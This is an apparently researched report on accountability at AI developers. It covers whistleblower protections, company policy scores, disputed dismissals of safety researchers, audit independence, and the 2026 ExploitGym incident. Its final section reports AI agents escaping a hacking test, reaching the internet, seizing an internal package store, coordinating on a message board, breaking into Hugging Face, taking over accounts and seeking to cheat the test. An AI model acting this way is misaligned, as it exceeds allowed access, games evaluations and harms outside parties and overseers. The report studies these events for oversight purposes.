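| AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill | Current and former employees and contractors | AI security flaws, breaches of federal law and failures to respond to serious dangers | It is not law |

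SB 53 counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, so a tester who foresees ten deaths would have to rely on other laws. Large developers must run an anonymous internal reporting channel, update each whistleblower monthly, and inform officers and directors, except any the report accuses, at least quarterly. If an employee sues and shows that a report contributed to their dismissal, the developer needs clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

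The definition of who is protected has drawn the most criticism. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted. SB 53 may not cover a data engineer who discovers a deleted test result, even though that engineer may know more about the deletion than anyone on the safety team. California's general whistleblower law would still protect the engineer if the deletion broke a law. Illinois has adopted similar provisions in SB 315, according to the Future of Life Institute.

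Since 2 August 2026, the EU's whistleblower directive has covered reports about breaches of the AI Act. The European Commission's AI Office, which enforces the act's rules for general-purpose models, has an online tool for anonymous reports. The directive's protections will help a researcher in Paris more than one in San Francisco, because member states' courts have little power over a dismissal in California.

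The federal bill, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would also stop companies from making staff waive their rights. That would ban some of the practices alleged in the 2024 complaint. In August 2026, Sayidali and colleagues were still urging Congress to pass a broader law than those proposed. They write as advocates, since one of the three, Karl Koch, helps AI whistleblowers speak out.

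Anthropic's staff gained further protection when the company listed its shares in November. If a listed developer tells investors that it follows its safety policy, a tester who knows that it skipped a required test could report it for misleading investors. A colleague who only thinks the policy is too weak could not, and Anthropic has already warned investors about catastrophic risks in general terms. The SEC can also pay whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties it collects in cases worth more than $1 million. A tester could therefore receive $5–15 million from a $50 million penalty, enough to compete with the value of their shares.

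A listed company's audit committee must have a confidential, anonymous channel for complaints about accounting. The company could easily open that channel to complaints about safety testing, as long as someone who receives them can understand them.

### What developers told the AI Safety Index

The Summer 2026 AI Safety Index asked companies 16 questions about whistleblowing. It also scored their policies from 0 to 10 on 29 criteria, which it drew from the EU directive, ISO 37002 and guidelines from the International Chamber of Commerce, with some additions specific to AI. Five companies scored above 0.5 on average:

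| | Anthropic | Google | OpenAI | Meta | xAI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Channels and coverage | 8 | 6 | 8 | 7 | 3 |
| Protection from retaliation | 7 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 1 |
| Investigation | 3 | 5 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Checks on the system itself | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Provisions specific to AI | 10 | 9 | 6 | 8 | 0 |
| Average | 5.7 | 5.6 | 5.4 | 4.7 | 1.0 |

The row on checks is the most worrying for an assessor. The Future of Life Institute found no company that tracks outcomes such as retaliation or whistleblowers' satisfaction, and none that watches for retaliation in the year after a case closes. The institute scores missing information as zero, so some companies may do these things without disclosing them.

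OpenAI answered the questions in detail. It said the people who handle reports can investigate senior management and hire outside experts without asking permission. It acknowledges reports within seven days and gives updates within 30 days, but did not commit to a final answer within 90 days. Its policy covers breaches of the safety framework, credible safety concerns and pressure to suppress them.

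OpenAI did not select misleading regulators, evaluators or the public about what its AI can do, and it did not list former employees among the people its policy protects from retaliation. It said it has non-disparagement clauses only in mutual agreements. Its confidentiality clauses can limit what people say in public, but exempt reports made internally or to regulators.

Anthropic said it had updated its public policy on breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy in February, adding reporting channels and a way to ask informally whether something might be a breach. It also has a broader internal policy. The institute gave Anthropic full marks for anonymous two-way communication, but zero on providing a separate route for complaints about senior executives and zero on deadlines, though SB 53 requires monthly updates regardless of company policy.

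Meta keeps its main policy private and summarises it in its code of conduct. It was still developing procedures for reporting breaches of its safety framework. Reports would ultimately go to its governance staff, its chief AI officer and its director of alignment and risk, though they might criticise decisions made by two of these recipients. Google and Z.ai, a Chinese developer, said nothing had changed since the previous year. The other four companies in the index did not return the survey.

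A company can have a good written policy and still have a poor record. Meta scored 10 for listing the forms of retaliation it prohibits. It has also enforced a non-disparagement agreement against Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director who wrote a critical memoir, and she faces a $50,000 penalty for each breach. An employee deciding whether to speak up about a model would presumably have heard of her case, even though it isn't about AI safety.

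### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

The index stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, so OpenAI's answers predate the dispute that began that autumn. On 1 October, the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the nonprofit that examined it from outside. Wang managed programmes on the safety team.

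*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) quotes OpenAI's statement at the time, which accused the three of having "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". A week later, on 8 October, the three published their letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies and gave their own accounts on social media.

Korbak wrote that OpenAI's head of safety told him in a meeting that the company no longer trusted him, and that a guard then took his badge and walked him out. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) quotes him as saying that the only reason he was given was the way he communicated with METR, and that he received no details and "nothing" in writing. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

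Korbak and colleagues deal with each person separately in the letter, which suggests several records that an assessor could request:

| Person | The researchers' account | Records to request |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Korbak | Contact with METR was part of his job, and he tried to follow the policies as they stood | The rules on contact with METR, with dates, and his messages |
| Balesni | He was working with other companies on keeping models' reasoning readable. Senior people supported this, and he removed sensitive details before sharing documents | Approvals from his managers, and the documents he shared |
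| Wang | She had access to an executive's email for recruiting and asked for its removal. She opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes | Requests to the IT department, and access logs |

All three deny leaking to The Information, which reported in September on concerns about monitoring OpenAI's newest model. They also say colleagues were circulating a rumour about a board-level memo that nobody had raised with them.

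OpenAI replied on 9 October that an internal investigation had found "a significant breach of trust" that went beyond what the three had disclosed, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI researchers say they were fired over safety warnings* (2026). It denied that the dismissals were related to raising concerns, and said it had never dismissed anyone for doing so. It told NPR that each had violated policies more than once and that the problem extended beyond their work with an outside evaluator. It also praised their contributions and said it agreed with their recommendations.

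ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) notes that the company gave no more specific reason. The company may have good grounds for this, such as the privacy of former staff, the risk of a lawsuit or the sensitivity of the information. METR declined to comment.

Outsiders therefore don't know which policies OpenAI says the three broke, what its investigators found, or whether other employees had done the same things without being fired. They also don't know whether any of the three had made a protected disclosure. Working closely with an evaluator and arguing for safety are not automatically disclosures under SB 53, even if firing someone for doing so would discourage others from doing the same.

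*The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), a commentary by Koch and two other critics, notes that OpenAI dismissed an employee who was a contact for evaluators less than three weeks after Altman, on 12 September, called giving evaluators "employee-like access" a great idea. The commentary suggests that the company fired people for sharing information it had promised to share. The available evidence does not establish this, because OpenAI says the violations were broader and nobody outside the company has seen the details.

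### What an assessor could conclude anyway

Korbak and colleagues say that policies for the investigation "were being developed in real time", while OpenAI says that the three broke clear policies. Both statements could be true if the company had clear rules on sensitive information in general but had not settled its rules for METR. An assessor could begin, without deciding who is right, by asking for OpenAI's written rules on talking to outside evaluators as they stood in August.

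If written rules existed and the three investigators had read them, OpenAI's account becomes more plausible. If nobody had told them about the rules, the company is partly at fault. If there were no written rules, any manager could decide afterwards that a conversation had gone too far, and the assessor would record a discretion point even if the manager had acted fairly. The letter asks OpenAI to set out how staff may work with outside safety groups. OpenAI agreed with the letter's recommendations, which suggests that there is something left to clarify, but its agreement was too general to count as an admission.

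The assessor could also check whether OpenAI recorded its reasons, who investigated, and whether the three had raised any concern about the person who made the decision. If Korbak is right that he received nothing in writing, the company could simply give written reasons that cite a specific rule whenever it dismisses someone who works on a safety investigation. Someone outside that person's management chain could review the decision first. Written reasons would also protect the company, because it would have a dated document to show a court or regulator.

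If Wang did report her own mistake within minutes, as she says, and the report contributed to her dismissal, the next person to open the wrong email may keep quiet. In US aviation, pilots who report an unintentional breach to a system run by NASA within ten days can usually avoid a penalty from the aviation regulator, and the confidential reports help others avoid the same error. OpenAI may have had other reasons for dismissing Wang, but a rule protecting prompt self-reports would be useful at any developer.

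This was OpenAI's second disputed dismissal of the year. In January the company fired Ryan Beiermeister, a safety executive who had opposed a planned erotica feature in ChatGPT. OpenAI said she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies, and that her departure was unrelated to her objections. Two disputed cases don't establish a pattern, and people who raise concerns can also commit misconduct. The assessor could compare dismissal rates between staff who have objected to a launch and similar staff who haven't.

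*OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on 31 October, twenty House Democrats asked Altman to protect whistleblowers and asked OpenAI to keep its pause on new models until independent oversight exists. A promise from Altman would be welcome, but dated rules and written reasons would be easier for others to check.

### Evidence from other industries

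In a study published in 2018, Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch analyzed more than 1.2 million internal reports from 936 listed US companies, using data from a hotline provider. An increase of one standard deviation in staff use of the hotline, roughly the gap between an average company and a fairly active one, was associated with 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits over the next three years and 20.4% less paid in settlements.

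Stubben and Welch's results suggest that a rise in reports is more often a sign that staff trust the channel and managers can fix problems early than a sign that the company is getting worse. The study can't prove that the reports prevented the lawsuits, because a well-run company may attract more reports and fewer lawsuits for the same reasons. Most hotline reports also concern matters like harassment and theft, which are far more common than a hidden test result.

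Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied who exposed 216 alleged frauds at large US companies from 1996 to 2004. Employees exposed 17% of them, compared with 10% for auditors and 7% for the SEC. Journalists and industry regulators also exposed more than the SEC. An AI developer that relied only on auditors would miss a large source of information.

Of the employee whistleblowers the study could identify, 82% said that, as a result of speaking up, they had lost their jobs, quit under duress or seen their responsibilities change significantly. Money may help explain why some came forward. Under the False Claims Act, people who expose fraud against the US government can receive a share of what it recovers. The Act covers much of health care, where employees exposed 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% in other industries.

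New York City's council has considered a proposal to give AI whistleblowers a similar reward, a share of the fines that follow a violation they report. Such a reward might encourage weak or malicious reports, though Dyck, Morse and Zingales found no sign that health care attracted more frivolous lawsuits. Someone who reports a danger that breaks no law would get no reward, because there would be no fine to share.

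Both studies have limits when applied to AI developers. Dyck and colleagues could count only frauds that somebody eventually exposed, so they can't tell us how many stayed hidden. AI researchers can find new jobs more easily than most accountants, which should make speaking up less risky, but many have millions of dollars in shares they would lose by leaving early.

### What silence means

Suppose a developer's channel received no safety reports last year. The board may take this as good news. Now suppose an anonymous survey shows that ten employees each had a serious concern during the year. If each would report a concern 40% of the time, and each decided independently, the chance of receiving no reports would be:

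(1 − 0.40)¹⁰ = 0.60¹⁰ ≈ 0.6%

If each would report only 5% of the time, it would be:

(1 − 0.05)¹⁰ = 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 60%

Receiving no reports is therefore about 100 times as likely at the company where staff keep quiet. An assessor who initially considered the two reporting rates equally plausible should now be about 99% confident in the lower one.

The calculation relies on the survey for evidence that employees had concerns to report. Without that evidence, a lack of reports could mean there were no problems. Employees also don't decide independently whether to report, because one badly handled case can deter a whole team. The chance of receiving no reports is therefore higher than 0.6%, even at a company where staff usually report 40% of their concerns.

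A board should be wary of a fall in reports after a disputed dismissal, because staff may have become less willing to report. If the number of concerns stays at ten and the share that staff report drops from 40% to 20%, the expected number of reports falls from four to two, and a board that looks only at the count could wrongly conclude that the company had halved its problems.

An assessor can gather better evidence by asking staff anonymously whether they had a concern, whether they reported it and, if not, why. The Future of Life Institute suggests that at least 70% of staff should agree that they can raise safety concerns without fear. With the board's permission, the assessor could also send a harmless test report through the channel and see who replies, how long it takes, and whether the sender's name reaches anyone who shouldn't have it.

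## Audits and the independence of auditors

Auditors examine a company's records even when nobody has used its whistleblower channel. Audits, unlike corruption risk assessments, also have experimental evidence behind them. The experiments took place in villages and factories, so it matters whether the reasons audits worked there also apply to an AI developer.

### Village roads in Indonesia

*Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007) describes an experiment in 608 Javanese villages that were each about to surface a road with sand, rocks and gravel, typically on a budget of about $8,800. Government auditors usually checked about 4% of such projects. Before building started, Olken told a random selection of villages that auditors would definitely come and would read their findings aloud at a village meeting.

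When the roads were finished, engineers dug ten holes in each one to estimate how much material it contained. They also checked local prices and asked villagers about wages, so Olken could compare what each road had cost with what the village claimed to have spent. Some sand blows away even when nobody steals it, so the team built four short test roads to measure normal losses.

About 28% of road spending was missing in villages that had not been promised an audit, compared with about 19% in villages that had. The threat of an audit seems to have mattered more than the auditors' visits, because villages they had already visited did no better than villages still waiting for them.

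The auditors reported a problem in 90% of the villages, but most of the problems were procedural, such as missing receipts or a tender nobody had put in writing. Such findings rarely prove a crime, which may explain why so much money still went missing. But they were useful, because villages with better paperwork tended to lose less money.

Officials in audited villages gave more of the project's jobs to their relatives, a practice the auditors did not check. Officials may have done this instead of stealing, though relatives may also have been more reliable workers. Similarly, if auditors examined only an AI developer's public releases, pressure to cut corners could shift to decisions about internal use.

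### Brazilian municipalities

In 2003 Brazil's federal government began to choose municipalities by public lottery and audit how they spent federal money. The programme had reached 1,949 municipalities by February 2015. Because the lottery picked some of them more than once, *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* (Avis, Ferraz and Finan, 2017) compares municipalities facing their first audit with others audited before. Corruption was about 8% lower in those with an earlier audit.

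An audit also made later legal action, such as a police crackdown or a conviction, 20% more likely. Using a model of how mayors behave, Avis and colleagues attribute 72% of the fall in corruption to fear of these legal consequences, and much less to voters removing corrupt mayors. They found no fall in mismanagement. A bad safety decision at an AI developer may look more like mismanagement than theft, so audits may do less to prevent it.

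The programme protects its auditors from influence in several ways. The government recruits them by competitive examination and pays them well. Ten to fifteen auditors go to each municipality for a week or two, and the central office randomly selects the projects they inspect. An auditor who sees clear evidence of corruption elsewhere must notify the central office, which decides whether to open a new inspection.

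Ferrali and Kim, in *How to reduce bureaucratic corruption?*, point out that short visits leave less opportunity for capture. They also found that the audits did little in the short run to change the behaviour of bureaucrats, as opposed to politicians. The one improvement was in management practices, and only in highly corrupt municipalities.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The auditors in Indonesia and Brazil worked for the government, but an AI developer usually hires its own. The most relevant experiment is therefore one from Gujarat, an Indian state where highly polluting factories must submit an audit every year. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested what happens when the factory no longer chooses or pays the auditor.

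The existing rules looked strict. An audit firm could work for the same factory for at most three years in a row, and it could lose its certificate for a false report. But factories paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit that cost roughly 40,000 to do properly at a typical textile plant. Some auditors were presumably not taking the readings.

Auditors who measured soot and dust from boilers reported that 7% of factories exceeded the legal limit. Independent engineers who measured the same pollutant found that 59% did. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, where they would show compliance without looking suspiciously good.

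The sample contained 473 factories. For about half of them, the researchers made four changes:

- They assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
- They paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings were closer to the engineers' earned more, up to 52,500 rupees, and the least accurate earned 35,000.

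Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported higher pollution where the new rules applied, so the improvement came from the incentives and not just from better auditors. The factories also polluted less, especially the dirtiest ones, which faced the harshest penalties.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes together, so they can't tell how much each one contributed. They argue that the changes depend on each other. A factory could bribe its assigned auditor if there were no repeat visits, and an auditor known for leniency would still attract clients without random assignment.

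### What may not carry over to AI developers

Audits worked in these places partly because bad findings had consequences. In Indonesia, the effect was largest where the village head faced re-election within two years. In Gujarat, the regulator had cut off water or electricity to about a tenth of the factories in the year before the experiment. An auditor who finds that an AI developer broke its own safety framework may achieve little unless a board, a court or a regulator acts on the report.

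The experiments also measured things that someone could measure again. A second team can repeat a test of whether a model helps with biological weapons, but it can't directly measure the quality of the judgement behind a release decision. An auditor of that decision can check who made it, what evidence they saw and whether their written reasons match the evidence. The Indonesian result gives some hope that such checks are worthwhile, since poor paperwork there was associated with missing money.

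Finally, there were hundreds of villages and factories to audit, but only a handful of companies train the most capable models. If there were five, auditors could visit them all, so choosing among them by lottery would be pointless. Researchers also would not learn much by auditing three and comparing them with the other two.

Lotteries could still be useful inside a company. Suppose a developer produces 100 test reports a year, and an outside team repeats a random 20% of the tests. If staff falsified five reports, the chance of catching at least one would be about:

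1 − 0.80⁵ ≈ 67%

If they falsified only one, the chance would be 20%. One false report may be enough to launch a dangerous model, so the team should always repeat the tests that a launch depended on and use the lottery to choose among the rest.

Credit ratings may be a closer comparison than factory audits, because large clients pay a few specialised firms to judge complicated products. Duflo and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Günter Strobl and Han Xia that compared an agency paid by the companies it rated with one paid by investors. The two agencies' ratings of the same companies differed more when the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. This suggests that expertise and a professional reputation don't remove the incentive to please a client.

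### Internal audit and the three lines

An internal audit function is a team inside a company that checks whether management's controls work and reports to the board. Schuett (2024) argues in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* that AI developers should set up such teams, which are already common in other industries.

Schuett relies on the widely used Three Lines Model. The first line provides the product and manages its risks, which at an AI developer would be the job of the research and product teams. The second line, such as a safety team, helps and challenges the first. The third line, internal audit, tells the board whether the other two are doing their jobs. Outside auditors and regulators are more independent than internal audit.

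A safety team can't audit itself, because members who designed the tests for a new model and advised on its launch have a reason to conclude that the tests were adequate.

Internal auditors could also receive reports from whistleblowers and give directors information that doesn't pass through management. Schuett admits that audits slow work down, that senior management can capture the auditors, and that the benefits depend on whether the auditors can recognise poor practice. Studies have linked internal audit to stronger controls and better fraud prevention, but this may be because well-run companies are more likely to have good internal auditors.

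Reporting to the board does little to make the head of audit independent if the chief executive sets their bonus. A board committee should appoint the head of audit, set their pay, decide any dismissal, and meet them without executives present. This would do less at Meta or SpaceX, where the founder can replace the board. Internal auditors should also not hold large amounts of company shares, for the same reasons that apply to the safety lead with $20 million.

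### What an auditor examines

Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, turn the proposal into a more detailed design. They distinguish audits of the model, of the systems around it, and of governance, meaning how the company makes and oversees its decisions:

| Audit of | Example of a question | How quickly the findings become outdated | Cost |
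| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The model | Do the tests show what the model can really do? | Quickly | High |
| The systems around it | Would anyone notice if someone copied an unreleased model? | Less quickly | Medium |
| Governance | Who can override a safety objection? | Slowly | Low |

Developers already pay outsiders to test their models, but Gomez and colleagues see little evidence that outsiders also check governance or whether companies follow their safety frameworks. METR, which has tested models for OpenAI and Anthropic, does not consider itself an auditor.

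Testing a model is different from auditing the decision to launch it, because a model could pass every repeated test even though the company had ignored its own rules. In a hypothetical case, a model gave useful help toward a biological weapon in 9 of 40 trials. A tester would repeat the trials and might get 8 or 11. An auditor would find out whether the executives who approved the launch ever saw the original result. If the summary they received said "no significant help", the auditor would ask who wrote it, whether a reviewer objected, and whether the launch date was already fixed.

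Gomez and colleagues describe four kinds of information an auditor might need. Structural information, such as policies and organisation charts, is the least sensitive. Procedural information includes internal reports and descriptions of controls, and operational information includes interviews, incident records and the results of internal tests. Technical information, such as code and system logs, is the most sensitive.

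Policies and charts show an auditor only what was supposed to happen. To audit the decision about the 9 trials, the auditor would also need the original results, the drafts of the summary and interviews with the people who wrote them. A company can protect its secrets by using a clean room, a controlled space where auditors can examine material without taking it away. It can also give different auditors different levels of access, or limit how long they have it.

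Auditors employed by the company pose less of a security risk than outsiders, but they are less independent. Gomez and colleagues see advantages in having a head of audit inside the company who brings in outside specialists. The inside auditors could handle the most sensitive material while the outsiders add credibility. But the outsiders will be only as independent as the head of audit if that person decides what they see.

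An annual audit of a model would soon be out of date, because developers release a major model roughly every 110 days, according to figures in the paper. The paper rates audits of governance as the longest lasting because governance should change more slowly. That seems optimistic for 2026, since Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between January and July. An auditor should therefore record which version was in force on the day of each decision and examine the changes between versions.

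### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceX and the chipmaker Nvidia signed an accord with President Trump. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that its four points include controls on what models can do, outside assessment, and an independent board committee to review progress. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but the White House announced no means of enforcement.

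*Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) reports that Trump also said the companies would be "policing each other". Several of them have financial reasons to be lenient with one another. Google and Nvidia own shares in Anthropic, and SpaceX rents computing capacity to it. Someone outside the companies would be a more useful reader of the auditors' reports. *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Trump planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety. Whether the board could help would depend on who sat on it and whether it received those reports.

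The accord originally had no deadlines, but the companies agreed on some on 3 December (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). By 31 December 2026, each company is to hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety, and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum standards for those controls in place and will "aim" to have the board committee meet to review compliance.

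The pledges remain voluntary, and Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract on December 31 and receive no report for two years. Companies have four weeks to find an auditor, so they may choose a firm that already works for them. That is the easiest choice, but such a firm also has the most to lose from a critical report. The board committees may meet before it is clear whether the new standards work.

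The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying that companies will "form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety". This wording makes the auditor's role unclear, because monitoring is a job for operational managers and risk and compliance staff. If an auditor helps to run the monitoring and later reports on whether it worked, it is checking its own performance. Monitoring a model also wouldn't reveal who decided to ignore a warning.

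### Audits required by law

Illinois has gone further than the accord with SB 315, a law signed in July 2026 that requires large developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes it as the first state law to do so. A legal duty is harder to abandon than a voluntary pledge, but Gujarat's factories were also legally required to submit audits. If developers choose and pay their own auditors, as companies usually do, Illinois will need another way to detect lenient ones.

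The European Union combines checks run by companies with the power to send in its own experts. Developers that sign its code of practice for general-purpose AI must make someone responsible for assuring the board that the company manages severe risks adequately. Gomez and colleagues note that this person can rely on internal auditors, external auditors or both.

The code also asks signatories to have independent outside evaluators assess their riskiest models, and to give any resulting reports to the AI Office. They can skip the evaluation if a model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if they looked for qualified evaluators and couldn't find any. The second exception could become important if experts remain scarce, and it gives a company that doesn't want an evaluator a reason not to search hard for one.

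Under the AI Act, the European Commission can evaluate a model and appoint independent experts to do it. These experts are the closest equivalent to Gujarat's reformed auditors, because the developer neither chooses nor dismisses them. If a developer refuses access, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. However, the Commission can evaluate a model only in certain circumstances, such as when the documents it has requested aren't enough to show whether the developer is complying.

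The main arrangements compare as follows, with some answers inferred from the way companies normally hire auditors:

| | Chooses and can dismiss the auditor | Pays | Sets the questions | Reads the report |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| White House accord | The developer | Presumably the developer | Mostly the developer, within a broad remit to monitor safety | Presumably management and the board committee |
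| Outside evaluators under the EU code | The developer | Presumably the developer | The developer, following the code | The developer and the AI Office |
| Experts appointed under the AI Act | The Commission | Presumably the Commission | The Commission | The Commission |
| Anthropic's outside reviews | Anthropic, but its trust must approve the reviewers | Presumably Anthropic | Anthropic's policy | Anthropic and its trust |

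Congress may eventually set a national rule. In October 2026, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web reported that the draft would not require evaluators to have a licence. Requiring licences would reduce the already small number of evaluators, but it would also let the government revoke a dishonest evaluator's licence. The draft would also override some state laws, though Anthropic said it would rewrite that wording.

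A federal law would also need to regulate how auditors are paid. Banning fees that depend on the result would stop a developer from buying a particular conclusion outright, but the auditor would still have a reason to please the developer in order to win next year's contract, which may be worth far more than any bonus. Paying auditors from a common fund would reduce that incentive only if developers could no longer choose their auditors.

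### Keeping auditors independent when experts are few

Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment and 34 in the second, which was plenty for random assignment. Suppose only five organisations can audit an advanced AI developer. Two of them already sell it other services, and a third has just hired its former head of testing. If the law excludes all three and also requires a change from last year's auditor, only one may remain, so random assignment would achieve nothing.

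Because qualified auditors are scarce, applying every remedy at full strength would be a mistake. Regulators could instead assign individual auditors at random from a common list, mixing AI specialists with ordinary auditors. The shortage is worst for auditors who can test models. An experienced bank auditor may know nothing about training a model, but can still compare the date of an approval with the date of the test it relied on. Gomez and colleagues likewise find that governance audits need little specialised technical equipment and can use established methods.

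Pooled fees don't require any additional experts. Each developer could pay into a fund, perhaps in proportion to its spending on computing, and the fund would pay auditors a fixed amount high enough to cover thorough work. The developers should not run the fund themselves, because an auditor who embarrassed one of them could then lose work from all of them instead of just one.

Rotating audit firms looks less promising on its own. Gujarat limited an audit firm to three consecutive years at a factory, but auditors there still filed false reports on a huge scale. Three former heads of the SEC urged Congress to make listed companies change audit firms regularly, but the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 did not require it. US rules instead make the lead partner on an audit step aside after five years. Rotating partners suits AI developers better, because a new firm could need months to understand a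 company's systems, and managers could exploit its ignorance in the meantime.

Repeating some of the auditor's work is valuable but expensive. Government bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute could do it, since they don't depend on developers' fees. They could repeat a sample of tests, or read a sample of files and check whether they reach the auditor's conclusions. Paying auditors more for accuracy, as in Gujarat, would be reasonable for tests but risky for judgements, because nobody knows the right answer and an auditor could earn more by guessing what the second reader was likely to say.

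People also move between auditors and their clients. Under Sarbanes-Oxley, a firm can't audit a listed company for a year if that company's chief executive or finance chief recently worked on its audit. A stricter rule could ban AI auditors from joining any developer for a year after they leave. Suppose an auditor earns $200,000 and a developer offers $800,000. The ban would cost the auditor:

$800,000 − $200,000 = $600,000

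If auditors were banned from later joining any AI developer, many talented people would avoid auditing. A ban on joining only the developers they had recently audited would prevent the most worrying moves and leave them other places to work. A similar rule should stop people who recently worked for a developer from auditing it, so that nobody audits decisions they helped to make.

An auditor with several clients may also be more independent than one with a single client, as the study of drug advisers suggests. If a firm earns equal fees from six companies, losing one costs it about 17% of that income. If it earns everything from one, a critical report could put it out of business. But a firm that works for rivals knows secrets that each would like to have, so developers may give it less access.

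Some protections are easy to adopt. Listed US companies must disclose when they change their financial auditor and whether they had disagreed with the old one. An AI developer could promise to do the same for its safety auditor and let the departing auditor publish a response. The dispute over OpenAI's three dismissed safety researchers suggests that developers should also have written rules on what employees may tell the auditor, because even an independent auditor can still learn nothing if staff are afraid to answer its questions.

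## One decision assessed from start to finish

In July 2026, AI agents (models that use software tools on their own) escaped from a test at OpenAI and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. The test, ExploitGym, measured hacking ability, so OpenAI had switched off some of the safeguards it uses for customers. The agents were not supposed to reach the internet, but they reached it through another company's software that OpenAI ran on its internal systems, then looked for ways to cheat on the test.

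People at OpenAI had seen signs of trouble beforehand, and more than once someone decided to continue. For each decision, an assessor using the seven-step method would ask who knew about the signs, who decided, and whom they told.

### The dated record

Most of the dates come from OpenAI's technical report of 26 August 2026. The staff warnings come from The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026). In the table, "admitted" means OpenAI has stated the fact, "documents" means journalists say they have seen messages showing it, and "alleged" means people have claimed it.

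| Date in 2026 | Event | Status |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Months before July | Two employees email executives that OpenAI is not properly monitoring its newest models during tests | Documents |
| Soon after | Executives reply that tests must move fast so that models come out on time | Alleged |
| Soon after | OpenAI adds no safeguards in response | Alleged |
| Around 26 May | An internal team sees an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | Admitted |
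| 27 June | On-call staff trace suspicious activity to ExploitGym and advise that the test need not stop | Admitted |
| 5 July | Responders find that agents have taken control of an internal store of software packages, and OpenAI takes it offline | Admitted |
| 7 July | OpenAI restarts its hacking tests | Admitted |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Admitted |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces a break-in by an unknown attacker | Admitted |
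| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the break-in and tells Hugging Face | Admitted |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public | Admitted |

The executives' reply counts as alleged because the newspaper does not make clear whether the reply was among the messages it saw. 凤凰网's *OpenAI员工早前警告AI模型失控被无视，模型突破测试环境攻击Hugging Face等机构* (2026), a Chinese account of the same article, gives the response of OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri, who said that the company takes every safety concern seriously, has internal channels for raising them, and recognises that it needs to improve faster. His response neither confirms nor denies the exchange.

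Reuters' *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026) cites five people who say that employees began raising security concerns with top leaders and the board before ChatGPT launched in late 2022. Some came to believe that management cared more about keeping pace with competitors. These are also allegations, and they concern the company's security in general rather than this test.

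Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents took over users' accounts on Hugging Face and probed the site as early as May. OpenAI acknowledges that agents used Hugging Face accounts that month, but says it has no evidence linking this to the later break-in. OpenAI does not say whether the team that noticed the unauthorised internet access in May knew which sites the agents had visited.

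### What outside investigators could check

OpenAI let two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, examine the incident at its offices. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they spent six days there, interviewed nine OpenAI researchers and analysed about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had communicated on the message board and about 700 of them joined the attack.

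The investigation was only partly independent. METR took no payment, though it used about $400,000 in free computing credits. OpenAI chose which dates the team would cover and could redact any non-public information, but it invited the team back twice and supplied more data when the researchers pointed out gaps. METR acknowledges that it did not want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected its judgement calls during drafting and redaction, but it stands by its conclusions. An assessor would record METR's concern about discouraging companies as a properly disclosed conflict of interest.

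For an integrity assessment, the scope is a bigger limitation than the terms. METR studied the agents' behaviour, not the incidents in May, OpenAI's own investigation or its plans for repair. METR also did not see OpenAI's report before publication or check its claims. Everything the public knows about what staff and managers did between May and July therefore comes from OpenAI or from employees who spoke to journalists.

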